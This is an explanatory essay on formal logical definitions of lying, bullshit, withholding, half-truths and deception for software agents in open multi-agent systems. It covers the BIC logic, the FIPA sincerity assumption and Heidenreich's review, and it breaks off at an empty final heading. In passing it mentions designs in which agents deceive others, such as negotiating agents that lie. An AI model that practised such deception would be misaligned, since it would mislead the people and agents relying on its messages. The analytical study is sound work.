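# Why formal definitions of deception matter for agents in untrustworthy environments

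## Why can an agent among strangers not assume that others are sincere?

A formal definition of deception states in logic what must be true of a speaker, a hearer and a message for the speaker to have lied to, deceived or otherwise misled the hearer. Deception has had a place in computing since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It became a practical subject much later, when programs began to deal with other people's programs over networks. Logicians and computer scientists then rewrote philosophers' accounts of lying as formulas. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines lies, bullshit, withholding information and half-truths in this way, each by what the speaker believes and intends.

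*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reviewed this work and called defining dishonest notions "a key step to enable intelligent agents to act in untrustworthy environments". Whether this is right depends on what an exact definition lets an agent do that a rough sense of whom to trust would not. One reason to take the claim seriously is that a standard language for messages between agents made no allowance for lying.

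### Agents, strangers and a used machine

In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in information, holds beliefs and goals, and acts on its own or its owner's behalf. Its "beliefs" are what it treats as true when deciding what to do. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact. If one company writes all of them, for instance to run its own warehouse, a false message is a bug that the company's engineers can look for. In an open multi-agent system, agents with different owners and goals can enter and leave freely. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh names electronic commerce as a natural use for such systems. He infers that designers have to treat the members as autonomous, with few constraints on what they do, and as heterogeneous, with few constraints on how they are built.

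Suppose a buyer's agent is looking for a used machine. It finds a seller's agent that it has never dealt with and asks about the machine's condition. The seller's agent replies that the machine "was serviced this year".

The two programs work for people whose interests conflict. A recent service makes the machine worth more, so the seller gains if the buyer's agent believes there was one, whether or not it happened. The buyer's agent has only the message, since any workshop invoice is in the seller's files. It also cannot inspect what the seller's program has stored about the machine. Singh emphasizes this last obstacle, arguing that nobody can verify an agent's beliefs without access to its internal construction. He adds that even full access would not be enough, because the theories of belief then current did not determine a unique set of beliefs for a given program. He concludes that agents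 in open environments cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. He allows that a speaker may reveal its insincerity, for example by making contradictory statements at about the same time, but a careful liar will avoid that.

Secure messaging does not let an agent assume that others are sincere. In *The challenge of trust*, a report on a workshop about deception and fraud among agents, Falcone and Firozabadi (1999) point out that encryption has very little to do with whether information about a trading partner is reliable. A signed message can show who sent a claim about a service, but the claim may still be false.

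### Believing, intending and communicating in symbols

To describe the buyer's predicament exactly, one needs a notation that keeps apart what the seller's agent says, what it believes, and what it wants the buyer's agent to believe. Ordinary propositional logic has no means of doing so. It has sentences such as $p$, "the machine was serviced this year", and ways of joining and negating them. Sakama and colleagues add three operators, and call the resulting logic BIC after their initials. With $a$ for the seller's agent and $b$ for the buyer's agent:

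- $B_a p$ means that $a$ believes $p$.
- $I_a p$ means that $a$ intends $p$ to be the case.
- $C_{ab}\,p$ means that $a$ communicates $p$ to $b$, by any method, linguistic or not.

In BIC, a message reaches the hearer as soon as the speaker sends it, and an agent that communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it. Operators can be nested. For example, $I_a B_b p$ means that the seller's agent intends the buyer's agent to believe that the service took place.

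The position of the negation sign changes the meaning. The formula $B_a \neg p$ means that the seller's agent believes there was no service, while $\neg B_a p$ means only that it does not believe there was one, which is also true of an agent that has never looked at the file.

The meaning of the operators comes from possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way that things might be. Suppose that only two facts matter, whether the machine had its service ($p$) and whether its gearbox is sound ($q$). That gives four worlds, one for each combination. Before any message arrives, the buyer's agent can exclude none of the four. Since $p$ is true in two of them and false in the other two, the agent believes neither $p$ nor $\neg p$. If it then takes the seller's agent at its word, the two worlds without a service drop out. In both of the worlds that remain $p$ is true, so $B_b p$ is now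 true, and the agent still has no belief about the gearbox. (BIC itself describes a single moment and has no rule for the change from one state to the next. Sakama and colleagues remark that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit that purpose better.)

The general rule is that an agent believes a sentence when the sentence is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes. In symbols, for a model $M$ and a world $w$:

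$$(M,w) \models B_a\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad (M,u) \models \varphi \text{ for every world } u \text{ with } w\,B_a\,u$$

Here $w\,B_a\,u$ means that world $u$ is compatible with what $a$ believes at world $w$. Intention and communication are defined the same way, each with its own relation between worlds.

Sakama and colleagues place a few conditions on these relations. At least one world is always compatible with an agent's beliefs, so no agent believes a contradiction. The axiom for this is $\neg B_a \bot$, where $\bot$ stands for any contradiction, and most of the problems below come from it. If $a$ communicates or intends something, it also believes that it does. No condition requires the actual world to be compatible with an agent's beliefs. The model represents a false belief as one that excludes the actual world, as when the buyer's agent believes $p$ but nobody has touched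 the machine for years.

An agent modeled this way believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however remote, which no real program or person does. Logicians call this well-known problem logical omniscience, and Sakama and colleagues accept it as a limitation of their account.

With this in hand, a formula such as the following is easy to read:

$$C_{ab}\,p \;\wedge\; B_a p \;\wedge\; I_a B_b p$$

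The formula means that the seller's agent communicates to the buyer's agent that the machine was serviced this year, believes that it was, and intends the buyer's agent to believe it too. Sakama and colleagues call the first two parts sincere communication, and all three together intentional sincere communication. No axiom of BIC lets one derive $B_a p$ (the seller's agent believes the claim) from $C_{ab}\,p$ (it communicates the claim to the buyer's agent). Replacing $B_a p$ with $B_a \neg p$ therefore gives an equally consistent formula that describes a lie.

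### The sincerity assumption

The idea that speech and belief go together comes from speech act theory, the branch of the philosophy of language that treats saying something as a kind of action, such as asserting, requesting or promising. Under the philosopher John Searle's sincerity rule, which Sakama and colleagues quote, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to believing it. The rule is about what speakers owe their hearers, so it still holds even though people break it and hearers know that they do.

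The designers of agent languages turned the expectation that speakers are sincere into a formal rule. In the 1990s France Télécom developed Arcol, a language in which agents exchange messages, and offered it to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a body that set standards for such languages. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget specify that agent $i$ can perform the act "inform" towards agent $j$ only if $i$ believes the proposition, believes that $j$ does not yet believe it, and intends that $j$ come to believe it. The rule that a speaker believes what it asserts is therefore built into the language, and is called the sincerity assumption.

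The assumption survived into the standard. FIPA (2002) gives the formal model of "inform" as follows:

$$\langle i, \mathit{inform}(j,\varphi)\rangle$$
$$\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{RE: } B_j\varphi$$

FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform the act. RE is the rational effect, the result an agent would perform the act to achieve. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ already has a belief about $\varphi$ one way or the other, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ leans one way without being sure. The first precondition, $B_i\varphi$, is the one that matters here.

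The standard allows an agent that receives such a message to believe that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes the content depends, in FIPA's words, on its "trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". These provisions are hard to reconcile, because a receiver that has already concluded that the sender believes $\varphi$ has no doubt left about the sender's sincerity, only about whether the sender is right. FIPA noticed the problem. In a footnote to two neighbouring acts, "confirm" and "disconfirm", it acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, and puts such cases outside the scope of the specification.

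Assuming sincerity was sensible for Arcol's original purpose. Sadek and colleagues had built the software behind Arcol for telephone and Internet services in which a program cooperates with a human user, and they demonstrated it on a directory of voice services, where there is nothing to gain by misleading callers. When senders are sincere, the assumption is also useful because each message tells the hearer something about the sender's beliefs that it would otherwise have to work out.

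Sincerity is harder to assume in trade, and FIPA did have trade in mind. Its specification illustrates a call for proposals with one agent asking another for an offer on fifty boxes of plums. Munindar Singh had already objected in 1998, in a passage that Sakama and colleagues quote, that "you cannot use Arcol in settings where sincerity cannot be taken for granted". He gave electronic commerce and negotiation of any kind as examples. Pitt and Mamdani also argued in 2000 for relaxing the sincerity condition.

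### How a lie becomes a contradiction

In the logic of Sadek and colleagues, a buyer's agent cannot assume that others are sincere while staying alert for exceptions. The logic requires any agent that observes an act of communication to come to believe that the act's lasting preconditions hold. For "inform", this means that every hearer believes the rule "if $a$ says $p$, then $a$ believes $p$". The logic treats belief as BIC does, so we can write the consequences for the buyer's agent in BIC's notation.

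1. The buyer's agent registers the message about the service: $B_b C_{ab}\,p$.
2. By the built-in rule it believes that whatever the seller's agent says, the seller's agent believes: $B_b(C_{ab}\,p \supset B_a p)$. Hence $B_b B_a p$.
3. To conclude that the message is a lie, it would also have to believe that the seller's agent thinks there was no service: $B_b B_a \neg p$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $B_b B_a (p \wedge \neg p)$. The buyer's agent now takes the seller's agent to believe a contradiction.
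5. No agent believes a contradiction, and each agent believes that the others obey the same logic. So step 4 amounts to $B_b \bot$, which the axiom $\neg B_b \bot$ excludes.

The buyer's agent cannot even suspect a lie. To do so, it would need at least one world, among those compatible with its beliefs, in which the seller's agent says $p$ and believes $\neg p$. The rule in step 2 holds in all of those worlds, so no such world exists. An optimistic agent would give a lie a low probability and raise it as evidence came in, but the buyer's agent has no possible lie to assign a probability to. A seller's agent that ignores the standard can still lie by sending the same string of characters as an honest one, because the rule governs only how the buyer's agent interprets it.

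Suppose the buyer's agent later obtains the workshop's records and finds no record of a service. It can now believe $\neg p$, but it must still believe $B_a p$, so it can only conclude that the seller's agent made a mistake. It will blame poor record-keeping for what may have been fraud, and will accept the seller's next assertion as sincere.

The problem is worse if the evidence concerns the seller's state of mind. Suppose the buyer's agent learns that the seller's agent told a third agent, on the same afternoon, that the machine had not been serviced. Singh mentions this kind of slip as a way to catch an insincere speaker. Under the built-in rule, the two messages yield $B_a p$ and $B_a \neg p$, so the buyer's agent's beliefs become inconsistent just when it has the best evidence of a lie.

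A defender of the standard can only reply that a message sent without the matching belief was never an "inform". This preserves the rule, but the buyer's agent can then no longer tell which messages are informs, because that depends on the hidden belief it was trying to discover. Singh also objects that something plainly happens when agents exchange messages, even if they lack the "right" beliefs, and I think that objection is fair for any market.

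An agent that assumes sincerity rules out bullshit, a statement that the speaker believes neither true nor false, as well as lies. The contradiction takes fewer steps to derive for bullshit, since $\neg B_a p$ directly contradicts $B_a p$. But the assumption does not rule out half-truths. Suppose a mechanic serviced the machine in January and its motor failed in March. The seller's agent can report the service, believe every word, and count on the buyer's agent to infer that the machine runs well. This message is fully sincere, so even in a market where the assumption held, the seller's agent could deliberately lead the buyer's agent to a false belief.

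### Sincerity as a belief about one speaker

The remedy is to remove the sincerity rule from the language. Adding a message type for lies would not help, because message types are public, and an agent that announces a lie is not lying. Heidenreich credits this observation to Sklar, Parsons and Davies, who instead changed the preconditions of "assert". In their original version, an agent can assert $p$ only if it can argue for $p$ from what it knows and what its partner has already said. In the version for lies, that same information supports $\neg p$, and the agent can argue for $p$ only by adding information it does not believe. Both versions look the same to the hearer. Heidenreich objects that the altered act does not include an intention to deceive.

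That takes care of the speaker. On the hearer's side, sincerity can become something that the buyer's agent believes of some speakers and not of others. The organisers of AAMAS's *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (2009), held at an international conference on multi-agent systems, wrote that most agent models assumed trustworthy communication and that reality seldom matched this ideal. In a paper for the same workshop, the logician Robert Demolombe defined trust in another agent's sincerity as follows:

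$$\mathit{Bel}_i(\mathit{Inf}_{j,i}\,p \Rightarrow \mathit{Bel}_j\,p)$$

Agent $i$ believes that if $j$ informs it that $p$, then $j$ believes $p$. Apart from the arrow, which stands for a form of entailment, this is the formula from step 2 above. In Arcol it holds for every hearer, speaker and proposition, and no evidence can overturn it, whereas Demolombe treats it as one belief about one speaker and one subject. The buyer's agent may believe this about a dealer it has used for years but not about the stranger with the used machine, and it may give up the belief when the workshop's records arrive.

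### The case for defining dishonesty

Researchers saw the need for such a change before they agreed on what form it should take. Falcone and Firozabadi expected societies of agents to become more like human ones, including in their fraud, and complained that most models of agents neglected the problem. Their questions included what forms of deception exist, and how and why agents cheat one another. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped organise the workshop on which they reported, went further in the subtitle of his 2000 article "Artificial liars", writing that computers "will (necessarily) deceive us and each other". In 2003 the AgentLink community of researchers published a roadmap for the field in *Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and Preist, 2003). According to Heidenreich, it identified trust as a key challenge, meaning both users' confidence in their machines and agents' trust in shared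 norms and rules.

These authors had different aims. A buyer's agent needs to recognise dishonesty, but Sakama and colleagues are at least as interested in agents that practise it. They mention a medical robot that withholds the truth from a patient, and negotiators that do better by lying. They also write that an open environment like the Internet needs protocols that can detect deceptive agents, but say their paper does not deal with detection.

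The same problem applies to Heidenreich's "key step". He supports it largely by observing that many authors had formally defined trust, but few had defined lying or deceiving. This gap does not prove that filling it would help an agent. Heidenreich is cautious in his own findings, reporting that agent designers do not normally use the operators of modal logic and that there was no widely accepted way to apply the notion of a lie in practice.

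The failure of the sincerity assumption supports a weaker claim than his, namely that a buyer's agent needs a language in which $C_{ab}\,p$ can be true while $B_a p$ is false. Any logic that distinguishes the two operators provides this without defining a lie. The case for exact definitions is that $C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p$ covers speakers whom the buyer's agent should treat differently. A seller's agent that never checked the file may look it up if asked, and its answer will then be useful. If the seller's agent knows that there was no service, asking it again will only produce the same lie.

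## What exactly do the definitions of lying, deceiving and withholding say?

A seller's agent that never opened the file can send the same message as one that knows there was no service, so a definition has to distinguish them by what they believe and intend. Philosophers drew most of these distinctions before logicians wrote them as formulas, and the philosophical work also supplies tests for judging the formulas.

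### What a definition has to get right

The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions, which James Mahon sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The liar makes a statement, addresses it to someone, believes it is false, and intends the addressee to believe it is true.

A statement requires conventional signs, so a person can lie by nodding but not by faking a limp. Silence can be a lie only if the parties have agreed beforehand what it means. A lie also requires an addressee. If two criminals invent a meeting on the telephone because they know that the FBI is listening, they are trying to mislead the FBI but not lying to it, because they are not addressing it. Finally, the speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement, which rules out jokes, novels and irony.

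A statement can be a lie even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On this account, Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because they ended up with a true belief.

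A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving requires success. To deceive, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This can be done without making a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A seller could likewise deceive a buyer by putting a workshop's label on a machine that has never been in a workshop.

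Several philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the belief by means of evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by writing a book that purports to prove it, but not if he produces the same belief by operating on Ben's brain.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a much broader account in 1977, with eight kinds of deception. In their view, one can deceive people by causing them to acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or fail to gain a true belief, or by merely allowing any of these to happen. Mahon doubts that the four kinds in which the victim ends up with no false belief count as deception, since being ignorant is not the same as being mistaken.

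Heidenreich condensed this literature into two checklists. A definition of lying passes if it includes the four conditions and does not require the lie to succeed. A definition of deception must not require a statement, but it must require success, evidence, an addressee, an intention to deceive, and a speaker who believes the content is false or at least does not believe it is true.

### Lies

With $a$ again for the seller's agent, $b$ for the buyer's agent and $p$ for "the machine was serviced this year", Sakama and colleagues define a lie as follows:

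$$\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p) \;=\; C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge I_a B_b p$$

The seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that there was a service, believes that there was none, and intends the buyer's agent to believe that there was. This meets all four conditions, with $C_{ab}\,p$ covering both the statement and the addressee. The definition differs slightly from the philosophers' because $C_{ab}$ is not limited to language. If the seller uses a picture of a workshop visit to inform the buyer that there was a service, this can count as a lie in BIC but not under an account that requires conventional signs.

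Some speakers know that nobody will believe their words. In one of Mahon's examples, a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent. He tells this man that there are no informants in his organisation. He cannot intend the man to believe it, since the man is an informant himself. He wants the man to believe that the boss believes it, and so to feel safe. The formula above does not count this as a lie, so Sakama and colleagues add another for lies about the speaker's own belief:

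$$\mathit{LIE}^{B}_{ab}(p) \;=\; C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge I_a B_b B_a p$$

This kind of lie could be useful to the seller's agent. Suppose it learns that the buyer's agent already has the workshop's records. It can no longer hope to convince the buyer's agent that there was a service, but it can still claim there was one, so that the buyer's agent blames bad record-keeping and keeps dealing with the seller's agent.

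Under the common convention that asserting something also communicates that one believes it, this is an ordinary lie about $B_a p$ rather than $p$. The seller's agent communicates $B_a p$, believes it is false, and intends the buyer's agent to believe it, which satisfies all three parts of $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(B_a p)$.

Neither formula includes a motive. Sakama and colleagues therefore define a lie on $\sigma$ with an objective $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is what the speaker ultimately wants the hearer to believe:

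$$\mathit{O\text{-}LIE}_{ab}(\sigma,\varphi) \;=\; I_a B_b \varphi \wedge \neg B_a B_b \varphi \wedge B_a B_b(\sigma \supset \varphi) \wedge B_a \neg\sigma \wedge C_{ab}\,\sigma$$

Their example is a salesperson who wants a customer to buy a product. The salesperson does not think the customer has decided to buy, but thinks high quality would persuade the customer. He believes the quality is not high but says that it is. BIC has no operator for actions, so the formula represents the purchase as something the customer comes to believe. For the used machine, $\varphi$ could be "the machine is worth the asking price".

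This formula leaves out $I_a B_b \sigma$, the intention that the hearer believe the statement itself. Sakama and colleagues mention a woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She wants him to conclude that she cannot talk, and may not care whether he believes her about the stove. A lie with an objective is therefore not always a lie in the plain sense of $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}$.

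### Bullshit, withheld information and half-truths

The agent that never opened the file has no belief about the service to contradict. Its message fits the definition of bullshit, a notion that Sakama and colleagues took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt:

$$\mathit{BS}_{ab}(p) \;=\; C_{ab}\,p \wedge \neg B_a p \wedge \neg B_a \neg p$$

This formula does not mention intention. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may recommend shares without any idea whether they are a good buy. He does not care whether the client believes the advice, as long as the client thinks he is an expert. A salesman on commission may be just as ignorant, but he wants the customer to believe him. Sakama and colleagues add $I_a B_b p$ to cover cases like the salesman's, and call them intentional bullshit. The seller's agent produces this kind of bullshit.

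The formula uses belief, and an earlier version shows why this is better than knowledge. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009), described a lie as uttering $p$ while knowing that $p$ is false, and bullshit as uttering $p$ while knowing neither $p$ nor its negation:

$$\mathit{utters}_A(p) \wedge K_A(\neg p) \qquad\qquad \mathit{utters}_A(p) \wedge \neg K_A(p) \wedge \neg K_A(\neg p)$$

In the standard logic of knowledge, nobody can know a falsehood. Ibbieta would then not be a liar, because he could not know that Gris was not in the cemetery when Gris was in fact there. Now suppose a forged invoice has fooled a seller's honest agent into believing a false claim $p$. The agent does not know $p$, because $p$ is false, and it does not know $\neg p$, because it believes $p$. Its honest mistake would therefore count as bullshit. Caminada later loosens the notion of knowledge to a belief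 that one can defend against criticism, which helps the honest agent. Definitions that use belief operators avoid the problem from the start.

Withholding information involves keeping quiet about a sentence that one believes. Let $w$ be "the gearbox is worn":

$$\mathit{WI}_{ab}(w) \;=\; \neg C_{ab}\,w \wedge B_a w \wedge I_a \neg B_b w$$

The seller's agent withholds information if it believes that the gearbox is worn, does not communicate this, and intends that the buyer's agent not believe it. Without the condition about intention, the seller's agent would be withholding every fact it did not mention. This definition requires only an intention to keep the buyer's agent ignorant. An earlier definition, which Heidenreich takes from a 2010 paper by Sakama and Caminada, required the speaker to intend that the hearer believe the opposite, here that the gearbox is not worn.

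Withholding is not always wrong, and the formula also covers harmless cases, such as a householder who does not tell a robber where the valuables are. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that withholding is wrong where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to inform. Sakama and colleagues concede that BIC cannot express any of these. This limits the formula's use in trade, where a dispute over a hidden fault may well depend on whether the seller had to disclose it.

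A half-truth is sincere but misleading, like the report of the January service that leaves out the motor's failure in March. Let $r$ be "the machine runs well", and let $\mathit{I\text{-}SIN}$ stand for intentional sincere communication:

$$\mathit{HT}_{ab}(p,r) \;=\; \mathit{I\text{-}SIN}_{ab}(p) \wedge \neg B_a B_b r \wedge B_a B_b(p \supset r) \wedge B_a \neg r \wedge \neg C_{ab}\neg r \wedge I_a B_b r$$

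The seller's agent sincerely reports that the machine was serviced. It does not think the buyer's agent believes that the machine runs well, but it does think the buyer's agent believes "if there was a service, the machine runs well". The seller's agent believes that the machine does not run well, keeps quiet about that, and intends the buyer's agent to believe that the machine runs well.

This formula gives the wrong result when the seller's agent discloses more. Caminada had pointed out that misleading people with true statements depends on non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can overturn an old conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then drops that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. BIC has only classical implication, where extra premises never overturn a conclusion. If $p \supset r$ holds, so does $(p \wedge f) \supset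 r$ for any $f$.

Let $f$ be "the motor failed in March", and suppose the seller's agent also sincerely reports this, intending the buyer's agent to believe it. Every part of $\mathit{HT}_{ab}(p \wedge f, r)$ then follows from $\mathit{HT}_{ab}(p,r)$, so the combined report is still a half-truth. Sakama and colleagues claim that adding a sincere statement to a half-truth need not yield a half-truth. Their claim is intuitively right, but it does not follow from their formula. They could reply that after the disclosure the seller's agent would no longer expect the buyer's agent to believe $p \supset r$, but BIC has no rule for how an agent gives up a belief.

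### What follows from the formulas

Once the definitions are in symbols, one can prove how they relate.

**Every statement that a speaker wants the hearer to believe is sincere, a lie or bullshit.** In symbols:

$$(C_{ab}\,\sigma \wedge I_a B_b \sigma) \;\equiv\; \mathit{I\text{-}SIN}_{ab}(\sigma) \vee \mathit{LIE}_{ab}(\sigma) \vee \mathit{I\text{-}BS}_{ab}(\sigma)$$

A statement of $\sigma$ is sincere if the speaker believes $\sigma$, a lie if the speaker believes $\neg\sigma$, and intentional bullshit if the speaker believes neither. These cases cover every possibility, and they cannot overlap because no agent in BIC believes both $\sigma$ and $\neg\sigma$.

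The classification depends only on what the speaker believes about $\sigma$, so half-truths count as sincere. Even if a buyer's agent established that the seller's agent was sincere about the service, it would still not know what the seller's agent wanted it to conclude. The classification does not cover the crime boss or the hourly consultant, because neither intends the hearer to believe the statement itself.

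An agent in BIC also knows what it does and does not believe, so it cannot bullshit about its own beliefs. If the seller's agent that never opened the file says "I believe that there was a service", wanting the buyer's agent to accept this, it is lying. A bullshitter that is asked what it believes must therefore lie, tell the truth or decline to answer.

**A lie withholds its own negation.** In symbols:

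$$\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p) \supset \mathit{WI}_{ab}(\neg p)$$

The definition of withholding $\neg p$ has three parts, and a lie about the service supplies each of them:

1. The seller's agent communicates $p$. BIC does not allow an agent to communicate a contradiction, so it does not communicate $\neg p$.
2. It believes $\neg p$, by the definition of a lie.
3. It intends the buyer's agent to believe $p$. An agent that believes $p$ does not believe $\neg p$, and in BIC agents intend whatever follows from what they intend. So the seller's agent intends the buyer's agent not to believe $\neg p$.

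One act can therefore be lying and withholding at once, although an agent cannot both lie about and withhold the same sentence. Half-truths also involve withholding. When the seller's agent reports the January service to suggest that the machine runs well, it withholds the information that the machine does not run well.

The first step of the proof relies on the rule that no agent can tell the same hearer both $p$ and $\neg p$. In practice, a careless liar may say both and so reveal that it is lying, but BIC cannot represent this because it models only a single moment.

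**A lie joined to a truth is a lie.** Let $q$ be "the gearbox is sound", and suppose that the seller's agent lies about the service but is sincere about the gearbox:

$$(\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p) \wedge \mathit{I\text{-}SIN}_{ab}(q)) \supset \mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p \wedge q)$$

It communicates both sentences, so it communicates their conjunction. It believes $\neg p$, so it believes that $p$ and $q$ are not both true. It intends the buyer's agent to believe each sentence, so it intends the agent to believe their conjunction.

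A combined claim can be a lie even if one of its parts is not. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who claims that he can type and write technical texts. If he believes he can't write technical texts, the combined claim is a lie, but he may still be an excellent typist. Likewise, a buyer's agent that catches a lie in "serviced this year, with a sound gearbox" has not learned which part was the lie.

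Two claims that are each bullshit can form a lie when combined. Suppose the seller's agent knows that the owner paid for either a service or a gearbox repair, but not both, and has no idea which. If it claims only that there was a service, or only that there was a repair, it is bullshitting. If it claims both and wants the buyer's agent to believe both, the combined claim is a lie, because the seller's agent believes that they are not both true.

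### Agents that know too much logic

These proofs are short partly because agents in BIC are logically omniscient, and because their intentions and messages carry every logical consequence too.

Every agent in BIC believes every logical truth, so none can lie or bullshit about a matter of pure logic. Sakama and colleagues call such lies "meaningless", but a real agent can easily tell one. Suppose a seller's agent sends a price list, a set of delivery rules and the claim that its proposed schedule is the cheapest they allow. The claim can be checked by calculation alone. If the seller's agent has not done the calculation, its claim is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In BIC, however, both the seller's agent and the buyer's agent already know the answer. The definitions therefore do not fit claims that are hard to compute, and an agent with little computing power most needs to be able to doubt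 those claims.

Omniscience also makes sincerity too easy to achieve. Suppose the seller's agent lies that there was a service but believes that the paint is new. "There was a service" implies "there was a service or the paint is new". The seller's agent communicates this weaker sentence, believes it, and intends the buyer's agent to believe it, so by definition it is sincere about the weaker sentence while lying about the stronger one. Anyone counting an agent's lies and sincere statements would have to count only the sentences it actually sent.

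### Why deception needs causes and changes

Adding $B_b p$ to the definition of a lie is not enough to define successful deception, because the buyer's agent may hold the false belief for another reason. For example, it may have believed in the service all along because of an old advertisement and never processed the seller's message. In that case the seller's agent lied, but the lie did not produce the false belief.

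Barry O'Neill's definition of deception (2003) is open to an even simpler counterexample:

$$I_a B_b p \wedge B_a \neg p \wedge B_b p$$

Here the seller's agent can deceive the buyer's agent without doing anything. It only has to hope that the buyer's agent will believe the advertisement. Sakama and colleagues call this result "rather odd".

Their own remedy is an operator for causes. They write $x \Rightarrow y$ for "$y$ is a consequence of $x$", which requires at least that $x$ and $y$ both be true. They then define one kind of deception for each kind of dishonesty:

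$$\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(\sigma) \Rightarrow B_b \sigma \qquad\qquad \mathit{I\text{-}BS}_{ab}(\sigma) \Rightarrow B_b \sigma$$

$$\mathit{WI}_{ab}(\sigma) \Rightarrow B_b \neg\sigma \qquad\qquad \mathit{HT}_{ab}(\sigma,\delta) \Rightarrow B_b \delta$$

In the advertisement example, $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p)$ and $B_b p$ are both true, but $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}(p) \Rightarrow B_b p$ is false, so the seller's agent attempted to deceive but did not deceive. Sakama and colleagues present these definitions informally and do not work out the logic behind them.

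The definitions also do not mention what the hearer believed beforehand. A lie may give the buyer's agent a new belief or stop it from abandoning an old one, and both cases satisfy the same formula.

This lack of a "before" affects the definition of a half-truth. The definition requires that the seller's agent believes that the buyer's agent believes $p \supset r$, but does not believe that the buyer's agent believes $r$. It follows that the seller's agent does not believe that the buyer's agent believes $p$. Yet in BIC the message arrives as soon as the seller's agent sends it, so a speaker who is certain that the hearer immediately accepts every message could never tell a half-truth. Presumably the intended condition is that the hearer did not believe $r$ before the message, and expressing that requires a logic with at least two moments.

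Dynamic logics can express how a lie changes the hearer's beliefs. Hans van Ditmarsch and co-authors write $[¡\varphi]\sigma$ to mean that $\sigma$ is true after a lying public announcement of $\varphi$. With this notation, one can state that the buyer's agent did not believe $p$ before the announcement but does afterwards. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets model a trusting hearer as one that finds it more plausible that the speaker is truthful than that it is lying. Such a hearer accepts the lie unless it already knows that what the speaker said is false. Sakama and colleagues observe that these logics are mainly about how announcements change beliefs, not what makes an announcement a lie. They therefore complement BIC's account of the speaker's intentions rather than replace it.

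### How the definitions scored

Heidenreich checked the definitions he reviewed against his lists, including three definitions of lying in modal logic. Caminada's has neither an addressee nor an intention to deceive. O'Neill's is $C_{ab}\,p \wedge B_a \neg p$, where the communication operator includes the speaker's intention. Heidenreich faulted this definition too, because the speaker intends only that the hearer believe that the speaker believes $p$. The definition that Sakama, Caminada and Herzig published in 2010 passed every test, and it is the same as $\mathit{LIE}_{ab}$ above.

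No definition of deception passed. All six that he examined name a hearer and require the speaker to believe the content false or at least not to believe it true. On the other tests his findings were as follows:

| Definition of deception | Requires intent | Requires evidence | Requires success | Avoids requiring a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi and co-authors (1998) | no | no | in two of four versions | yes |
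| Meggle (2000) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jones and Firozabadi (2001) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| O'Neill (2003) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sakama and Caminada (2010) | in some versions | no | yes | yes |

Heidenreich names the definitions of Meggle, of Jones and Firozabadi, and of Sakama and Caminada as the most suitable, though each lacks one condition. He finds that O'Neill's definition also lacks only one, so it is unclear why he does not include it among them.

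The definitions by Firozabadi and co-authors are the closest to trade. They were meant to help detect fraud in trade procedures, where an agent breaks an obligation and makes its partner believe that it has fulfilled it. With $E_a$ for "$a$ brings it about that", one of the definitions is $B_a \neg p \wedge E_a B_b p$. For example, the seller's agent $a$ believes that there was no service and brings it about that the buyer's agent $b$ believes that there was. Unlike O'Neill's formula, this one makes the seller's agent responsible for the belief, but it does not specify how the agent produced it. Two further versions replace $E_a$ with an operator for attempts, so that an agent can count as deceptive even if it fails.

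Jones and Firozabadi added the means:

$$\neg B_a p \;\wedge\; E_a B_b E_a m \;\wedge\; \big(((E_a m \Rightarrow_s O p) \wedge B_b E_a m) \rightarrow B_b p\big)$$

Let $m$ be "there is a signed service certificate". The operator $O$ means "it ought to be that", and $\Rightarrow_s$ means "counts as, in the institution $s$". In a well-run market, issuing a certificate counts as establishing that there ought to have been a service. The formula then describes a seller's agent that does not believe there was a service but convinces the buyer's agent that it has issued a certificate. If certificates count this way, the buyer's agent concludes that there was a service.

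Only this one of the six definitions explains why a document convinces anyone. Heidenreich judges that it meets the success criterion, but the formula as he prints it guarantees the buyer's belief only if the certificate really has that standing. If it does not, the formula can be true even when the buyer's agent does not hold that belief.

### How far the verdict depends on the tests

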